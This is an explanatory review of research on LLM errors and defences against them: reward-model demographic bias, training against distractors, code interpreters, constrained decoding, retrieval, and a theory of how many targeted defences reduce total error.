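In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how reward models affect the treatment of demographic groups. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They labelled 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning both people should get the same advice, for example on saving money. In another 379 pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, the answer should depend on the group.

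The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on conversations without references to people. Standard reinforcement learning then made its responses more helpful, as scored by the reward model. But it also widened the gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and lowered accuracy on questions that require equal treatment.

The reward model contributed to this. It scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant difference would not affect training, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored relatively better under the prompt that had produced them, so training rewarded the model for tailoring its advice to the group described in the prompt.

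The defence adds a reward that depends on both groups of responses. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's responses to them, r the reward and τ a program that swaps demographic words, such as "she" and "he". Training reduces

loss = ½ [E r(x, y) − E r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½ [E r(x′, y′) − E r(x′, τ(y))]²

The first bracket compares the average scores of two sets of responses, one for each person, after the second set is rewritten to refer to the same person as the first set. Scoring both sets under one prompt cancels any constant preference for that prompt. The loss compares scores instead of words, so it does not penalise harmless differences in phrasing.

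This method achieved the best ratings for equal treatment in free-form answers and improved helpfulness about as much as standard training did. But it only slowed the growth of the differences, and the model never returned to its initial level of equality. Giving the loss more weight further narrowed the gap on yes-or-no decisions, but it made the model less helpful and worsened its ratings.

Three language models rated the responses, and their agreement was only fair after correction for chance. Each model was given one response at a time and had to compare it with a hypothetical response for the other group, so the ratings do not directly compare the two groups' responses.

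Demir and colleagues also tested whether the model still used demographic information when it mattered. They trained on both kinds of pair but applied the new loss only to the invariant ones. On the other pairs, they rated how well the responses used the information. These ratings fell under standard training but stayed near their starting level with the new loss. However, the model trained with the new loss did worse than the standard one on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, and its gap on DiscrimEval grew as much as under standard training. Applying the loss selectively therefore improved free-form answers but not yes-or-no decisions, and it may have made the model ignore some relevant differences.

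### Training with distractors

Lee and colleagues measured how documents, chats and similar text distract reasoning models, and also tried to train models to resist the distraction. Their training examples contain distractors, useful hints, both or neither. The hints matter because a model that ignored all added text would not use them. They compared fine-tuning on correct responses with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewards only a correct final answer, while the other also rewards reasoning that identifies the helpful information.

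The table gives Qwen3-4B's ordinary average over the 11 test datasets, none of which supplied training examples.

| Training | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 31.9 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| Reward for the answer | 47.7 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Reward for the answer and use of helpful text | 51.0 | 47.5 | 42.9 |

Fine-tuning made this model much worse, while both forms of reinforcement learning helped. Rewarding the use of helpful text added another two or three points. Lee and colleagues report a larger benefit with random documents, with the harmonic mean rising from 35.7 before training to 55.5. However, the harmonic mean of their 11 scores is only 44.6.

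Fine-tuning can help or harm. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it raised the ordinary average from 36.2 to 41.3 with random documents and from 26.8 to 34.7 with similar text, but lowered it from 37.2 to 26.0 with random chats.

Some of the gains may reflect generally better reasoning. With similar text, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics from 14.4 to 27.2, and training on problems without distractors might have done the same. Training another copy on the same problems with the distractors removed would separate the two effects. Testing every version on prompts without distractors would also show whether learning to resist distractors lowers accuracy on such prompts.

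Yang and colleagues generated arithmetic problems from graphs, which let them vary the number of irrelevant quantities in the training problems. Models trained with the most irrelevant quantities did best, both on problems like those in training and on problems outside the training range. Models trained on problems with up to seven steps still did much worse on longer ones. A search that explores several next steps and keeps those a second model rates highest raised scores on problems outside the training range by up to 6.29 points.

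Irrelevant instructions are another kind of distractor. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that the models it tested already gave the correct response a higher probability than a response that followed the distracting instruction. Its proposed training therefore strengthens an existing preference. The training rewards Qwen3-8B for the share of five requirements its response meets.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses training examples in which a marked block identifies the instruction to carry out. The examples also contain one to three irrelevant instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, which do not change the correct output. The model learns to follow the marker and does not have to judge relevance, so the method suits applications in which the developer knows in advance which text matters.

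## Tools, filters and output constraints aimed at one class of error

Developers use prompts and training to improve how the model itself performs an operation. They can instead hand the operation to other software, such as an interpreter for arithmetic or a search engine for finding facts. This kind of defence may remove nearly all the errors it targets, but the total error rate can fall much less, because other errors remain and the defence may add new ones. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on such defences and proposes a theory of how many a system needs.

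### Running code for arithmetic

A model that reasons in words has to predict the result of every calculation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the model write a short program instead and ran it in a Python interpreter. With Codex, an early model for writing code, this raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K from 63.1% to 71.6%. Using a calculator to correct the equations in the model's written reasoning raised accuracy only to 65.4%, partly because the correction procedure missed many calculations.

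According to Arbuzov and colleagues, calculation errors fell from 30% of failures on GSM8K to none, and reasoning errors and misunderstandings made up nearly all the rest. The original paper, by Chen and colleagues, does not include that breakdown. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures that remained on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The program contained wrong values in 47% of them, wrong logic in 33% and both in 15%. The other 5% were probably correct answers. They had no category for calculation errors and gave no matching breakdown for reasoning in words, so their figures don't show how many calculation errors the interpreter removed.

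*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) measures how tools affect the class of error they target, on a task where models predict what a piece of code will do. Tools corrected 58% of the computation errors, the most common kind of failure on this task. This figure does not show whether the tools also made correct answers wrong.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared total accuracy with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because code is useful but not sufficient for solving them. They also used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer.

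| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
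| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

Average error fell from 62.2% to 56.7%, but most of the improvement came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models improved by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Running code was optional, so the results measure the effect of offering the tool, not of using it on every problem.

When models used the code interpreter, their solutions had arithmetic mistakes less often, but nearly all models more often used faulty logic or made unsupported assumptions. For example, a model might test many numbers and accept the pattern without proving it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that tool access consistently weakens reasoning, although the judge preferred the solutions with code for two of the seven models. They also found weaker reasoning in solutions with more tool calls, but harder problems may cause both. These comparisons include only solutions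 with correct final answers, so they don't show that the interpreter caused any wrong answers.

Code can also introduce errors when the program does not match the problem. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the model first reason in words, then attend only to that reasoning while it writes the program.

### Forcing a valid format

Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, such as a form with named fields. Constrained decoding enforces it by removing every token that would break the format before the model's next token is chosen:

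p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_u p(u) if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and u runs over the permitted tokens. Every finished output fits the format, but an output that reaches a length limit may be incomplete.

Constraining a model's output guarantees its format but not the accuracy of its content. For example, a model filling in a refund amount might write "unknown" if it cannot find the order. If the format permits only numbers, the model has to write a number, and the software accepts a wrong refund where it would have rejected "unknown" as an error. Allowing "unknown" in the format avoids this problem.

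In Arbuzov and colleagues' table of before-and-after results, the entries for constrained decoding count only format violations. They show these violations falling to zero but not the change in total error, which would require checking the content with and without the constraint. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend, as an alternative, specifying the format in the prompt and checking the finished output against it. The software can then reject an invalid output instead of forcing the model to complete it.

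### Looking facts up

Retrieval gives a model documents, so it relies less on what it learned in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of factual accuracy with and without web browsing. The models wrote long answers, and OpenAI's o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them online. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

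| Subject of the questions | GPT-5 (thinking), no web | With web | o3, no web | With web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts (LongFact) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| People, places and other specific objects (LongFact) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies but only 24% to 43% of those on the other two sets. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it on all three sets.

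These rates are per claim, and a long answer contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 50 claims would contain at least one error 39% of the time. Error rates were also higher on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. With browsing on, 4.5% of claims by the thinking version of GPT-5 and 9.6% of claims by the faster gpt-5-main were wrong, according to OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

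Arbuzov and colleagues report that web access reduced GPT-5's factual errors from 47% to that 9.6%, but the two figures come from different questions and count different things, so comparing them does not measure the effect of browsing. The 47% is gpt-5-main's rate of wrong answers without the web on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

How much retrieval helps depends on what the model would otherwise have to remember. Academic references are especially hard to remember. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

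A model can also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 75% for the older o4-mini. But it gave slightly fewer right answers, 22% compared with 24%, and no specific answer to 52% of the questions. A retrieval system that answers only when it finds a supporting document could lower its error rate in the same way, so a test should count right, wrong and missing answers separately.

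### Filtering irrelevant text

Tian and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant material before the model sees it. A perfect filter would restore the model's accuracy on the clean prompt, so experiments that add distractors show how much filtering could help. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a perfect filter would reduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's total error from 67% to 16% when similar text was added to questions about several documents, but only from 18.7% to 12.3% when a random document was added to competition mathematics problems.

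A real filter may also delete something the model needs. Suppose it removes all the irrelevant text but makes a share d of the questions impossible to answer. Then

accuracy with the filter = (1 − d) × accuracy on clean prompts

The filter helps with the multi-document questions if d is below 61%, but with the mathematics problems only if d is below about 7%. On prompts with no irrelevant text, deleting needed material does harm with no offsetting benefit. Text that resembles the question does the most harm on some tasks and is probably also the hardest to filter out, so the largest possible gains may be the hardest to achieve.

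### Why a 90% cut may barely change the total

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, each for a single reason. Running code removes 18 of the 20 calculation errors but adds 8 errors in which the program solves the wrong problem. Retrieval removes 30 of the 60 factual errors but adds 9 in which a retrieved document leads the model to misread the question.

| Invented example | No defence | Code | Retrieval | Both |
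|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Format | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Facts | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Misunderstanding | 90 | 98 | 99 | 107 |
| Total errors | 200 | 190 | 179 | 169 |

Code cuts its class by 90%, yet the total error rate falls only from 20% to 19%. Retrieval cuts its class by just 50% but reduces the total about twice as much, because factual errors were three times as common. For one defence,

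relative fall in total error = share of the class × cut in the class − added errors / original errors

For code, this is 0.10 × 0.90 − 8/200, or 5%. Even if code added no errors, this figure could not exceed 10%, the share of calculation errors.

Arbuzov and colleagues treat a change in the mix of remaining errors as a sign that defences are selective. With both defences in the example, misunderstandings rise from 45% of all errors to 63%. The removal of other errors would have raised their share to 59% even if neither defence had added misunderstandings. Researchers therefore need error counts, not just percentages, to tell whether a defence adds errors.

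A wrong answer can have more than one cause. Some TAT-QA failures had both wrong values and wrong logic, and correcting only one would usually leave the answer wrong. Counting corrected mistakes would therefore overstate the fall in wrong answers.

### Bounded and open settings

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a few defences can prevent most failures in a bounded setting, such as answering medical questions from a fixed collection of documents. The tasks, formats, users, documents and grading rules there stay the same for a period, so the same types of error recur. In an open setting, new tasks and tools can keep producing types of error that existing defences do not cover.

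Their argument combines definitions, assumptions and a derivation.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| No finite set of defences covers every type of error in an open setting | Follows from their definition of an open setting |
| A bounded setting has a limited number of error types | Modelling assumption |
| The number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of observed failures | Postulate |
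| The most common types account for most errors, following a logarithmic curve | Approximation |
| A small number of defences is enough in a bounded setting | Derived from the assumptions |

The result about open settings concerns the worst case. Even if there were always more uncovered types, together they might be too rare to affect the average error rate much.

For bounded settings, the theory counts errors per hard decision, meaning a point in an answer where the model is especially likely to fail. The number of defences that suffices is

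m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

C is the number of error types, e is the error rate per hard decision without defences, and ε is the target rate. With 17 types, halving the error rate takes 5 defences and cutting it by 90% takes 13. The formula assumes that each defence removes all errors of one type and adds none, unlike the defences in the invented example. However, one tool may cover several types, which would lower the number needed.

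Getting a whole answer right is harder. An answer with 20 hard decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, is fully correct about 82% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires cutting the error rate per decision by 95%. Under the same formula, that takes 15 of the 17 possible defences, even if nothing else in the answer goes wrong.

The postulate about discovering error types is

types discovered after T failures ≤ A + σ ln T

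where A and σ are constants and the total number of types sets an upper limit. Testing it requires a discovery curve, which shows how many types researchers find as they examine more failures from one setting. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published such a curve. They estimate σ at 1.85 from a single collection with 17 types among roughly 10,000 failures, taking A as zero.

One point cannot show whether the curve is logarithmic or follows a power law. The logarithmic rule and the power law T^0.31, where T is the number of failures, both give about 17 types after 10,000 failures. After a million, the logarithmic rule gives 25 or 26 and the power law about 70. Arbuzov and colleagues also consider a power law and note that the required number of defences could still grow slowly with the length of an answer.

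They also find no adequate defence for four of the 17 types of error, in which the model fails at choosing what to do rather than at doing it. The car wash error is similar, because a calculator or search engine would not by itself make the model consider where the car has to be.

### Whether combined defences add up

Chen and colleagues' results allow a test of two defences together. Besides running code, they tried majority voting, which samples 40 solutions and takes the most common answer. The table shows the result of applying the earlier interaction formula for two cues to Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures. A negative value means that the gains from the two defences overlap.

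| Dataset | Neither | Code | Voting | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 63.1% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 80.0% | −6.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 76.4% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 89.1% | −6.5 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 40.4% | 64.5% | 44.4% | 68.1% | −0.4 |
| ConvFinQA (financial conversations) | 45.6% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 67.3% | +0.4 |

On the financial questions, the combined gain from code and voting almost exactly equals the sum of their separate gains. On GSM8K, adding code gains 8.5 points without voting but only 2 points with it. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because two defences cannot correct the same answer twice. But if code and voting corrected errors independently, using both would reduce the error rate to about 17%, and it fell only to 20%. They therefore seem to correct many of the same answers. Two defences could also gain more together than the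 sum of their separate gains, if many wrong answers contained two mistakes and each defence corrected a different one.

Defences can also work against each other. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting reasoning, but accuracy fell from 27.0% with the interpreter alone to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% without the interpreter. The instruction may have undone most of the tool's benefit, although the drop was only 19 of 1,000 problems and could partly be chance. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning avoided the loss and gave an accuracy of 27.6%.

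Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that the gains from different defences nearly add up when the defences act at different stages, such as retrieval and decoding, and that defences may interfere when they share the prompt. Their evidence for interference is a 2026 study by Le, in which instructions in the prompt interacted with instructions in the required output format. Their evidence that gains add up is weaker, because the largest gain they cite came from a system that splits up tasks and votes among parallel answers, and they acknowledge that this result does not show how different targeted defences combine. The GSM8K results are a counterexample to adding up, since running code and voting act at different stages but their gains overlap. A factorial experiment could test whether the gains from code, retrieval and constrained decoding add up by running all eight combinations on the same questions.
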